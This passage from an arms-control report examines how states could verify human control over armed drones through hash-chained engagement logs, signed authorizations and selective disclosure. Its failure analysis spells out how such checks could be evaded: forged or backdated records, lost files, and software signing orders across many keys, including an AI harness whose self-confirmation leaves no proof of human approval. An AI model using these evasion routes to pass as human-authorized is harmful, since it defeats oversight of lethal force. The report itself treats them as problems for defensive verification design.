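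Chains and trees also work well together. Bayer and colleagues imagined a company that chains its own records and regularly sends the latest hash to an outside service, which combines hashes from many companies in a tree. Under a weapons treaty, each console could keep a chain and the national server could build the tree. The chain would preserve the exact order of one crew's attacks, and checking any of them against the tree would take little computation.

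### How the logs could fail

The mathematics of hashing is the most reliable part of the scheme. Problems arise before a record is hashed and after one has disappeared.

The simplest problem is a missing record. A hash can prove that a video file existed, but nobody can rebuild the video from it. The state may have lost the file when a missile strike burned the server, or deleted it because it showed a crime. Gubrud and Altmann do not say how the treaty body should treat a file that the state cannot produce. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent an untrusted record keeper from destroying records, but say that keeping copies elsewhere can help.

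A treaty would need a rule about lost records. If a state in a large war makes 800,000 attacks in a year and may lose 1 per cent of the records, it can avoid explaining 8,000 attacks of its choice. A safer rule would count a missing file as a failed check unless the state can show what destroyed it, and would require an encrypted copy at a second site.

Unregistered weapons produce no identifiers. For these weapons, Gubrud and Altmann rely on registration, inspections and each state's own intelligence, and argue that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would need development and testing on a scale that is hard to hide. Altmann adds exchanges of information about weapon types, observation of manoeuvres, witness accounts and internet searches. These measures would probably reveal a fleet of large aircraft, but a few hundred quadcopters stored in a shed would be much harder to find.

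The argument about scale has weakened since 2013. Altmann wrote in April 2024 that autonomous weapons that search an area did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that drones in one test had full authority to select, strike and kill without human oversight. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such systems. If the claim is true, a state could make such an attack on a small scale and leave it out of any log.

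Registration would at least make it easier to judge the wreckage that Kallenborn wants investigators to examine. If a treaty required a glass box on every reusable drone, a wrecked drone that had never had one would violate the treaty regardless of how its targets were chosen. As with the V2U, investigators would still need to know who had handled the wreck.

False data are a more fundamental problem, because a hash seals whatever a computer feeds into it, including an old recording of an operator's hands. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious source "could insert garbage", and assume that the machines sending events to the log behave correctly when they send them. That assumption is reasonable for a company whose employees might tamper with its records, but not for a state that owns the camera, the console, the weapon and the log.

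Gubrud and Altmann argue that forging a log would take a lot of work, because every part of the console's record has to be consistent with the others and with the weapon's own data. An investigator might notice that the operator's hand moved before the target came into view, or that the same movement appears in the records of 40 different attacks. But a state that plans its deception in advance can generate consistent data, and Altmann concedes that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study.

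The deception is harder if the glass box receives signals straight from the camera and the firing control, so that no military computer can change them on the way. Inspectors would then have to trust the box, even though the party they suspect holds it nearly all the time. They can learn from an open design what a genuine box should do, but not whether the box in front of them is genuine.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with their instruments. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that inspectors under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian deployed nuclear warheads, mainly checked that a neutron detector responded to a test source and did little or no testing for tampering with the counter's software. Proving that such equipment is genuine "remains an open problem in arms control", according to the paper. The problem would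 be worse for glass boxes, because there would be thousands of them and they would be taken into combat.

Unreliable clocks would undermine the comparison between the order and the launch. If the clocks at the console and on the drone are each accurate to within one second, the measured interval can be wrong by up to two seconds. The compliant drone, which fired 0.7 seconds after the order, might then appear to have fired 1.3 seconds before it, and the drone that fired 0.7 seconds early might appear to have fired 1.3 seconds after the order. If each clock is accurate to a tenth of a second, the error is at most 0.2 seconds and the two cases are easy to distinguish. Satellite navigation signals provide that accuracy, but jammers often block them near a front, and an ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or so in a day.

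Gubrud and Altmann do not explain how to keep the clocks in agreement. The console could instead put a fresh random number in each order, and the drone's glass box could store that number in its entry for the launch. Bayer and colleagues point out that a document must have been written after an event if it reports something about the event that nobody could have predicted. An entry containing the number would therefore show, without relying on clocks, that the order arrived before the box wrote the entry. The scheme would have to change, because the drone currently receives the console's identifier only after the attack.

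Jamming also breaks the link that carries the identifier. If an operator approves an attack on a truck and the link fails a moment later, the drone may fire lawfully without ever receiving the identifier from the console. An investigator would then find the same record as if the drone had attacked by itself: a launch with no matching identifier. Gubrud and Altmann explain what the identifier proves but not how to treat a launch without one. The console could send the identifier after the drone lands, but that would not show that the two were in contact during the attack. A state could blame jamming for every missing identifier, and this would often be true on a front where jamming is constant.

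The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Adam Schiff introduced in June, would bar an uncrewed weapon that has lost its link from selecting and engaging any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. Investigators could then check for a violation by comparing the target in the operator's last order with the target the drone struck, but only if the drone's own data survived.

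Many drones attack by exploding. For these, Altmann proposes a variant in which the drone sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station stores the data and computes both hashes. This preserves some information but loses the main advantage of having two records, because the station now produces the drone's record as well as its own and no separate device registers the moment of attack. Any data from after the link fails is also lost. Altmann says that rules for these weapons still need to be devised. The scheme is weakest for cheap one-way drones, which have become some of the most common remotely operated weapons in Ukraine.

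### Would it be practical?

Altmann argues that these logs would be technically easy to introduce, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks and the hashing software is widely used. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, and considers a lack of political will the main obstacle.

Logging every engagement would take little computing power. The war in Ukraine gives an idea of the largest number of engagements a log might have to handle. The President of Ukraine said in a speech to soldiers that drones had hit 819,737 targets in a year and that Ukraine recorded every hit. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so it could have logged the year's hits in about eight minutes. The treaty body would need well under 100 megabytes to store the hashes and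 time stamps from both ends. Attacks that miss also need records, but even ten times as many records would fit on a cheap memory card.

Altmann's claim about cost is convincing for a large drone flown from a permanent ground station. It is less convincing for a small reusable drone, because a sealed box with its own clock, sensor and memory could be a noticeable part of the price, and its weight would reduce the range. One-way drones avoid most of that expense in Altmann's variant because the equipment stays at the console, which the crew reuses.

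Cars already carry a simpler recorder that shows whether a human or a machine was in control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself until the driver takes over. Each car with such a system must have a recorder that logs several kinds of event:

- The driver switches the system on or off.
- The driver overrides it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator.
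- The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, which may be that the driver has left the seat.
- The car starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure.

Every entry has a date, a time and the reason for the event, and the recorder must show which software version the car was running. The data must survive a crash and remain readable if the car loses power. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. A session report on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs describes the recorder's main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, with liability only a possible further use.

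New global rules for driverless vehicles call for a data storage system, UN News (2026) reported in June. A March proposal posted on GlobalAutoRegs would make image recording mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

Dozens of governments have agreed on what a control recorder must store, and manufacturers can build one. Weapons designers could borrow the practice of recording the software version, which Gubrud and Altmann do not list among their data. They could also borrow the requirement that the recorder be able to signal to the driving system that it is working. A weapon could then be designed not to arm if its glass box did not respond.

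Other parts of the regulation would be too weak for weapons. It requires time stamps accurate only to within one second, which is adequate for a driver taking back the wheel but would not separate the two drones in the example above. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so a weapon's crew could erase the record of an attack by generating enough harmless events. The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but does not require anyone to deposit a hash with an outsider. It relies on the carmaker to build the recorder honestly and on an approval authority to examine the design. A treaty body could not rely on a state's own weapons factory in the same way.

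Ukraine's army rewards units with points for each Russian soldier or vehicle they hit, and the units exchange the points for drones and other equipment. *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that at least two videos must confirm each hit a unit submits. In the case it describes, the attacking drone's video cut out at the end, and a surveillance drone filmed the soldier's body. Analysts in Kyiv examine thousands of hits a day, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. By 2026 about 95 per cent of the country's drone units were receiving equipment through the system, the minister in charge told Euromaidan Press in *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

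This answers the objection that soldiers in a major war have no time to save and upload recordings. The surveillance drone's video could also be a partial remedy for one-way drones, because its separate record survives the explosion. But the videos are meant to show what a unit hit, and neither camera points at the operator, so they would look much the same if software had chosen the target.

Units also have an incentive to upload their successes, because they earn points for them. They would not have that incentive under a treaty, and a crew that had carried out an embarrassing attack would benefit from losing the file. Misses earn no points, so the collection would be incomplete as a log even if every unit took part honestly.

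A soldier told the BBC that some Ukrainian units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that others attack vehicles already out of action to earn more points. A hash of the video would not expose a unit that claims another's hit, because the video is genuine and only the claim about who fired is false. Ukraine's analysts can compare rival claims and question both units, but a treaty body would depend on a government to do this, and that government might prefer not to find the answer.

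Nobody appears to have built a prototype of Gubrud and Altmann's scheme or published a trial of one. The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters was shown a diagram of it in 2014. Ten years later, Altmann still listed development and testing as work for computer scientists and engineers. The underlying methods are well proven. Surety's chain has been running for three decades, and Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on real computer logs. However, the connection between these methods and a weapon is untested, including the sensor that detects a launch, the box that must withstand months in a hostile owner's possession, and the clocks.

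National law may require logs sooner than a treaty does. Schiff's bill would require American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to record target selection, decision logic and operator actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers would also have to confirm that it provides "secure logging to enable traceability". Pentagon staff with the right clearance could audit the technology, but the section on records does not provide for depositing hashes with anyone outside the Pentagon. Depositing a daily root hash of the logs outside the Pentagon would be a small technical change, and would let Congress check later that the department had not altered them.

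Altmann suggests starting with simulations, which need no government's permission, and then testing hardware in joint exercises like those the United Kingdom and Norway held on nuclear disarmament. States could also begin without a treaty by depositing hashes with an intermediary they all trust, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. This confidence-building measure would let a falsely accused government release its video and prove that nobody had edited it since the attack, but it would not force an unwilling government to release anything.

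## Authenticated records of who authorized an attack

An authorization record is a digitally signed message, written before an attack, in which the holder of a particular key permits a particular weapon to strike a particular target. Changing the target afterwards invalidates the signature. The record is separate from the engagement log, which describes what happened in the attack, and a genuine record does not prove that the weapon hit the authorized target. The log can also be accurate when nobody permitted the attack.

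An armed force can file these messages as evidence of approval, or it can build the weapon so that it won't fire without receiving one. Only a weapon with this kind of lock meets the necessity condition for a human decision point. But a lock by itself leaves little evidence of who opened it. A combination padlock, for example, opens for anyone who knows the number and doesn't record who used it.

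### Keys and codes for nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have used both locks and authenticated orders for decades. Their oldest safeguard is a procedure called the two-person rule, which requires at least two vetted people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter, each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized actions. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* gives the aim as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access".

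Missile crews apply the same principle to a launch. The two officers of a Minuteman crew check the order against codes in a safe that neither can open alone, then turn two keys at the same time. On the older Titan II, the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both, according to an account quoted in Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018). These measures guard against an insider acting alone, but not against two people working together.

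Launch-order authentication lets a crew tell a real order from a false one. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the President can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons, and would first prove their identity to the Pentagon with codes reportedly printed on a card called the "biscuit". Missile and submarine crews then need a code from outside to launch, and bomber crews need one to use their weapons. The codes protect against impostors and against officers who might start a war on their own. The two-person rule doesn't apply to the decision itself, so nobody has to agree with the President, who by some estimates would have less than ten minutes to decide during a missile attack.

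Authentication also makes the order's route less important. In 2025, Air Force general Ty Neuman suggested that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the decision maker to the "shooter" (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). If the order carries a code that the routing software cannot produce, a fault in that software could lose or delay an order but not create one.

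A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists the threats PALs guard against: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and America's allies, who were the original reason for the locks. Around 1960, American inspectors visiting allied airfields found foreign pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

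Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, but the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims only that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. A coded lock also depends on people keeping the code secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the unlock code at American missile silos was once 00000000, which the Air Force denies.

| Control | What it enforces | Against whom | What it leaves open |
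|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Nobody handles or launches the weapon alone | A lone insider | Two people acting together |
| Launch-order authentication | Crews act only on an order from the President | Impostors, and officers acting on their own | Whether the President decided well |
| Permissive action link | The weapon will not arm without a code | Thieves, allies, rogue troops | Who entered the code |

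These controls all work only if the government that owns the weapon is trustworthy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites permissive action links (PALs) as evidence that states can credibly lock certain weapons. PALs do show that engineers can build a lock that is very hard to bypass. But the United States can rely on its PALs because American officials hold the codes, which is also why PALs give a rival no assurance about what the United States will do. Anyone verifying human control has to guard against the owner, who builds the lock, issues the keys and can remove the lock.

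### What a signed authorization contains

Computer security already has formats for narrow, signed permissions. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes one for AI programs that test a client's network by attacking it. The permission specifies who issued it, which program may use it, which operator is responsible, which machines are in scope, how far the attack may go and when the permission expires. The program may narrow these limits while it works but may not widen them.

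A version for an armed drone might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Drone 118 | No other drone can use the order |
| Target | The truck on track 7, inside a marked area | The order covers nothing else |
| Action | One missile | The drone cannot attack again |
| Time limit | 14:07:38 to 14:07:53 | The order lapses before the facts change much |
| One-time number | Chosen at random by the drone | Nobody can record the order and send it again |
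| Evidence | Hash of the picture on the operator's screen | Ties the approval to what the operator could see |
| Operator | Signature from key 2207 | Identifies who approved the attack |
| Commander | Signature from key 0316 | Identifies whose authority the operator acted under |

The evidence field has a precedent in *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data. Its record of a human approval includes the evidence the approver viewed and the exact version of the plan they approved.

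The order travels from the console to the weapon in six steps:

1. The drone sends the console its picture of the truck, its own identity and a fresh random number.
2. The operator marks the truck, and the console fills in the fields and displays them.
3. The operator and the commander each sign the same text with their own keys.
4. The console sends the signed text to the drone's release module.
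5. The module checks both signatures against public keys that it has held since before take-off. It then compares the fields with its own identity, its clock, the number it issued and the target it is tracking.
6. If everything matches, the module fires and cancels the number. If anything fails to match, it stays locked and reports the reason.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) applies the same all-or-nothing test to robots under the control of a language model. The robot acts only if every required field matches, and a refusal comes with a code such as EXPIRED or OBJECT_OUT_OF_SCOPE. If the signer wants to allow alternatives, the signed text has to list them, because the robot's planning software may not infer any later. On the drone, the test would produce refusals such as these:

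- Jamming delays the order until 14:07:58, five seconds after it expired.
- The order reaches drone 119.
- Somebody on the network replaces the truck with a house, so the signatures no longer fit the text.
- The enemy recorded yesterday's order and transmits it again, but the drone has already cancelled its number.
- The operator has signed and the commander hasn't.

The target is still the hardest field to check, because the module has to rely on the tracking software to identify the vehicle ahead as the approved truck.

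Inspectors could test the lock without reading any code by sending the drone defective orders on a firing range and checking that it rejects them. This test would detect a broken lock, but not a hidden mode that bypasses it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states may want to prove to one another that their drones are configured to require a human in the loop. With signed authorizations, the specific claim to prove would be that the release module accepts no order without valid signatures.

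### How long an approval should last

Expiry times are meant to help the supervisor, but they can block a response the supervisor has authorized. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a group of air and ground drones that needed a supervisor's authorization to respond to an intruder. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor's decision came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed sighting, but in none when it came after 20 seconds. The intruder had been in the camera's view for only about 8.5 seconds, so by then the evidence had expired, and no new sighting arrived during the 15 seconds that the authorization was valid.

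The paper treats this as correct behaviour because a late approval should not revive old evidence. It also concludes that designers should set the lifetime of the evidence according to how long people need to decide, as well as how often the sensors report. A four-second lifetime in effect forces the operator to hurry.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress for a minimum decision window of five seconds, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. A release module could enforce this by refusing any order that arrives less than five seconds after the drone sent its picture. Five seconds would stop a reflexive button press, but it is a quarter of the 20 seconds one source said officers spent on each of Lavender's targets.

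American policy already contained a looser form of expiry. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the Pentagon directive then in force, which required a weapon to complete its engagements within the period its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop or seek further input from the operator.

### From a valid signature to a human decision

Suppose an investigator has a signed authorization for the attack on the truck, and both signatures are valid. To conclude that a person decided on the attack, the investigator has to assume all of the following:

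- Nobody forged the signatures.
- The officers made them before the attack.
- The registered holders used their own keys.
- A person, and not a program, caused each signature.
- The approval was for this truck, and not for anything that fitted a broad description.

Even then, the operator may have given the picture no thought.

Forgery is the least likely failure today, but investigators may examine a signature years after an attack, and a weapon may stay in service for decades. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The company's AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found it in about 60 hours with occasional human guidance. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. The Hacker News (2026) reported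 that HAWK's designers withdrew it a day after the announcement. No system in use depended on HAWK, and one of the designers, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that it was not completely broken, though a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. A treaty should still account for the possibility of an attack on a method that weapons rely on, so owners must be able to replace the signing software in the field.

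Backdating is easier than forgery because the state holds the genuine keys. If a drone attacks by itself on Tuesday, an official can write an authorization on Wednesday, date it Tuesday and have two officers sign it. The official can also copy the random number from the drone's memory, and the signatures will be valid. Only evidence outside the state's control can expose the backdating, for example a hash of the authorization in a glass box on the drone or in the treaty body's files. Such a hash would also protect old records if somebody later learned to forge the signatures.

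A shared key does not identify the individual who authorized an attack. Some systems store the same secret at both ends of the link, so the weapon itself can produce a valid code. *From Capability to Assurance* warns that such a code proves only that some holder of the key made it, and recommends digital signatures, with the secret key held only by the party that grants permission. Digital signatures remove the secret from the weapon, but people can still lend each other their signing cards. A crew of three that has to sign an order every minute will probably leave one card in the console for the whole shift.

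A program that signs automatically can produce a flawless record without any human involvement. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server that passes an AI model's commands to a drone. Before a dangerous command, the server sends the model an "are you sure?" prompt with a random code that works once, for a short time, and only for that command. The model returns the code, and the server accepts the confirmation. This is a sensible way to catch the model's mistakes, but the record doesn't prove that a human approved the command.

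A safety device in American warheads suggests a partial remedy. The device is a switch that isolates the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of pulses that signals human intent. Designers may not store that pattern in the weapon, and a person has to enter it. The switch cannot detect who is entering the pattern, so the safeguard depends on keeping the pattern away from the machine.

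A drone crew could keep each signing key in a handheld device with a small screen and a button that the targeting computer cannot press. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest considering a "handshaking" step, in which the operator and the system confirm the command to each other. These measures should work well against an impatient crew or a careless contractor. But a state that wanted to cheat could build a device that signs without a button press, so inspectors would have to examine the devices as well as the drones.

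### Standing permissions and broad targets

Some proposals move the human command earlier. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops "advance control directives", which people draw up before an autonomous system is deployed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would turn a mission plan into rules on a chip inside the drone. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the rules and sends back its records when the communications link is restored. The paper's example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

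If a weapon attacked under such a plan, an investigator could trace the attack to a genuine signature and a named commander, which would help hold somebody accountable. But unless the plan identified the particular target, the signature would be evidence only of an activation, however recently the commander signed.

Broad permissions are easy to detect because anyone who can read an authorization's target field can see how much it covers. A treaty could limit each authorization to one target or defined group and set a maximum area and duration. The release module could then reject any that exceed these limits.

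A state might respond by having software split one broad permission into 200 narrow ones and sign each. If a person needs 20 seconds to examine a target, they can approve only three a minute, so 200 signatures a minute from one key would reveal that software was signing. If the signatures were spread over 67 keys, each key would sign about three a minute, which would look normal. A checker can't tell from the signatures whether 67 real operators hold those keys, and so needs other evidence that they do.

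### Fingerprints and second signers

A fingerprint or iris reader on the signing device would make it harder to lend a key. It would show that the registered person was probably at the console, but not that they had looked at the picture. Gloves, dirt and injuries would cause the reader to reject authorized people, sometimes when a signature was urgently needed. Stolen fingerprint data would be a lasting problem because an army can't replace a soldier's fingerprints the way it can replace a card. A state that makes its own readers could also feed them a stored scan. Biometric checks are therefore much more useful to a commander who wants to know which soldier signed than to a rival who distrusts the commander.

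A second signer helps guard against a lone operator who is reckless, mistaken or using a borrowed card. How much it helps against mistakes depends on whether the second person checks the evidence. Suppose each signer misses 30 per cent of wrong targets. If they examine the evidence independently, about 9 per cent will get past both. If the second signer simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 30 per cent, and it may be little better if both rely on the same software label. The nuclear rule addresses part of this problem by requiring each person to know the task well enough to spot a wrong action.

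A second signer from the same army gives a rival little extra assurance, because the same government can give orders to both signers. Signers who answer to different governments would be more convincing. The 1996 Pentagon manual describes such an arrangement for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO allies. The American unit guarding a weapon hands it to the allied unit only after a valid order has arrived through both the NATO and the American chains of command. Allies that operate drones together could split the signing keys in the same way. Each government would then have its own evidence of what it had approved, and both would have to take part in any cover-up. But a country fighting alone is unlikely to give a foreign officer a veto over its attacks.

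### Jamming and delay

If a weapon cannot fire without a signed order, an enemy can disable it by blocking the order. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, lists the drawbacks of any control link: an enemy can disrupt or capture it, it may reveal the weapon's position, and it always adds some delay. Signatures help with capture, because an enemy who takes over the link still cannot write a valid order, but they don't prevent disruption, hide the weapon's position or remove the delay.

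Requiring more signers makes jamming more effective. Suppose each message has a 60 per cent chance of getting through. An approval needs a picture to reach the operator and an order to reach the drone, so it succeeds on the first attempt 36 per cent of the time. If a commander elsewhere must also receive the picture and return a signature over an equally bad link, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. The crew can try again, but only until the evidence expires.

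Altmann observes that delay hardly matters against a much weaker opponent. Against an equal one, an army can lose the target, or the weapon itself, because of the seconds lost on the link and the minutes a person may spend thinking. This risk is highest for moving targets in heavily jammed areas. For a bridge or a bunker, the officers can sign the order before take-off, and the drone can carry it.

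Nuclear forces faced a similar trade-off. The American military resisted PALs for years, then accepted them partly because it could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. For a long time the US Navy left its submarine missiles without coded locks, partly because messages do not reliably reach a submerged submarine. It instead used procedures that involved much of the crew. Drone forces have a similar reason to want signed orders, which would stop an enemy from commanding their drones, but they also share the Navy's reason to resist a lock that depends on a radio link.

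Commanders will probably insist on an emergency override, like the waivers in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. An override removes the human decision point, so a treaty that allows one could require a senior officer to sign it and limit it to named weapons and a fixed number of hours. The treaty could also require the release module to mark every attack made under an override. Investigators could then count those attacks separately and ask the officer why the override was necessary.

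## Checking records without exposing military secrets

An investigator must see at least part of the record of an attack to check a signature or question an override, but an armed force has sensible reasons to refuse access. Thirty seconds of targeting video, together with the operator's commands and the codes of the people involved, contains several kinds of secrets, some of which lose their value within a week while others stay valuable for decades.

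### What an engagement record gives away

| Secret | How the record reveals it | How long it is useful to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Coordinates, or the view from a console camera | Hours or days for a mobile crew, years for a permanent base |
| Tactics | The order, timing and direction of a series of attacks | Weeks or months, until the force changes its methods |
| Rules of engagement | Which targets operators attacked or refused, and whose approval they needed | Until commanders issue new rules |
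| Software weaknesses | Moments when the tracker lost a target or picked the wrong one | Until engineers fix the fault, which in an old weapon may be never |
| Sensor quality | How sharp the picture is at a known distance | The life of the camera, often ten years or more |
| Identities | Names, codes, voices and hands | Decades, because operators may face reprisals long after a war |

These lifetimes are rough estimates, but they differ enough to matter. No single protective method suits every row.

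Records can also reveal more together than they do separately. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' report on three years of joint experiments in checking the dismantling of nuclear warheads, warns hosts of inspections that answers that are harmless separately may become sensitive in combination. One video might show that a drone's camera could make out a truck at four kilometres on a clear day, while two hundred would let an enemy work out the camera's range at night, in rain and through smoke.

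*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a follow-up report by Norway and the United Kingdom, advises states to ask why they classify each piece of information. Two governments may be able to share some secrets with each other without making them public, especially if the one disclosing a secret can compensate for the disclosure. For example, an army can change its radio procedures the day after revealing them, but it can't replace every camera.

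### Sealing now and disclosing later

The simplest protection is the delay in Altmann's scheme, in which the state seals the record and the treaty body sees it later. The treaty body then has to trust only that the record was true and complete when the state sealed it.

Delaying disclosure protects locations well and tactics fairly well. It does little to protect sensor quality or identities, and in a war that lasts several years, the same drones may still be flying when the record is due. Delay also makes checking less effective, because a violator has already benefited by the time the violation comes to light a year later.

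Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a way to release a large declaration in small pieces, with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, which would also have served as a list of targets if talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would put the list into a hash tree and hand over only the root, a code short enough to write on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one entry at a time, shortly before inspectors visited that site. Each entry could have an inner layer that stayed sealed for longer, containing, for example, the number of warheads.

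The tree has an entry for each of 151,200 points on and around North Korea, spaced between one and two kilometres apart. Only 100 to 200 entries would describe a site, and the rest record that nothing is there. Every entry also contains a random number, because otherwise the Americans could hash the word "nothing" and see which entries matched. If they suspected a hidden site, they would name its coordinates and North Korea would open that entry. An inspection could wait if the entry declared the site, but inspectors would have to visit if it recorded nothing there.

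A state at war could seal its list of attacks in the same way. If a front 1,000 km long and 50 km deep were divided into one-kilometre squares, with an entry for each square and hour, the list would have 1.2 million entries a day. Proving what is in one of them would take only 21 hashes. If a missile hit a farmhouse at three in the afternoon, the treaty body could ask the state to open the entry for that square and hour, and would learn nothing about any other attack. If the entry was empty, investigators could test the state's claim that it made no attack there at that hour against the fragments in the farmhouse.

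### Disclosing a sample

A treaty body doesn't need to see every record to find out whether unapproved attacks are common. If a share *p* of attacks had no human approval and the treaty body draws *n* records at random, the chance that at least one unapproved attack is among them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of attacks without approval | Number in a year of 800,000 attacks | Records needed for a 95 per cent chance of drawing one |
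|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 8,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 800 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 30,000 |

The number of records to sample hardly depends on the size of the war. A sample of 300 covers fewer than one in 2,600 of the year's attacks, so the state keeps nearly all of its locations and tactics secret. Sampling doesn't hide how good the camera is, because a single clear video shows that.

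The calculation holds only if the list of attacks is complete and an examiner would recognize a violation from the record. If examiners recognize only half of the unapproved attacks they see, the treaty body needs about 600 records instead of 300. If the state leaves its unapproved attacks off the list, no sample will include them.

The rules for drawing the sample matter as much as its size. The treaty body has to draw it after the state has sealed the records, or the state will know which ones to alter. Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to prefer choosing the order of inspections itself, perhaps starting with sites the Americans already knew about. A state that chose its own sample of attacks could leave out any that lacked human approval. Refusals create the same problem as lost records, because a state allowed to withhold 1 per cent of its records as too secret could withhold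 the records of those attacks.

Violations may also cluster in time. Suppose an army made 2,000 attacks on the first night of a war, half of them without approval, and had approval for every attack during the rest of the year. Those 1,000 unapproved attacks are about 0.1 per cent of the annual total, so a random sample of the year's records would need thousands to have a good chance of including one. Five records drawn at random from that night would have a 97 per cent chance of including one. Inspectors should draw extra records from the periods when a state had most to gain by dropping human approval.

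### Redacting a sealed record

Blacking out part of a file changes its hash, so it no longer matches the original's. To allow redaction, the state has to hash each part of the record separately and combine the hashes in a tree before it hands over the root, the single hash at the top.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a prototype that lets one country check selected details of another's warhead records without seeing the rest. Whenever somebody moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, the owner records eleven fields, including the location, the operation and the people responsible, and sends the other side only the entry's root hash. At agreed intervals, the other side may ask for particular fields from particular entries. The owner supplies those fields, along with a few hashes that prove they were in the original entry. Each hash combines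 an American hash function with a Russian one, so a forger would have to break both, and neither country has to trust the other's function.

Disclosing one field of a record can reveal another that is still hidden. If Russia learns that an American warhead underwent maintenance in Texas, it can infer that the warhead was already in Texas when the previous entry was made, because maintenance doesn't move it. Similarly, if the record of an attack discloses the times of the order and the launch, the interval between them may reveal whether the command went through a satellite.

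Video is harder to redact than a table. A state could cut each frame into 100 tiles, hash them separately, and later disclose only the nine around the target. The treaty body would know that those tiles were genuine, but would have to trust that the other 91 showed nothing important, such as a bus pulling up beside the target. British inspectors faced a similar problem in Norway, where their hosts had covered some of the equipment. A cover might have been protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a shielded container for removing plutonium.

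### Letting somebody else look

An intermediary that both sides trust could examine the whole record and report only its conclusion. Unlike Altmann's intermediary, which holds only hashes, it could determine whether the operator had time to look at the target. The checker would learn one finding per attack and would have to trust the intermediary's honesty, competence and computer security. Security would be a serious worry because a spy who broke in could steal the records of several armies at once.

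Alternatively, inspectors could examine the records in their owner's building. Norway and the United Kingdom tried a similar arrangement for nuclear disarmament in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, and wrote on numbered note pads that their hosts collected and reviewed. Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. But the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, so some had a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

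Britain and Norway swapped roles in Britain in December 2010, and this time the hosts had instructions to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the facility and could not identify the routes someone might have used to remove material.

Inspectors could read engagement records under similar rules. They would watch the video in a guarded room and leave with a few lines of approved notes. But they would need a computer to check the hash, and according to the 2010 report, hosts would be unlikely to let inspectors bring computers into sensitive areas. If they used the host's computer instead, it could display the right hash next to the wrong video.

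### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that examines secret data and shows inspectors only an agreed answer. Nuclear inspectors need one because the radiation from a warhead can reveal its design. If both sides trust the device, no outsider has to see the measurements.

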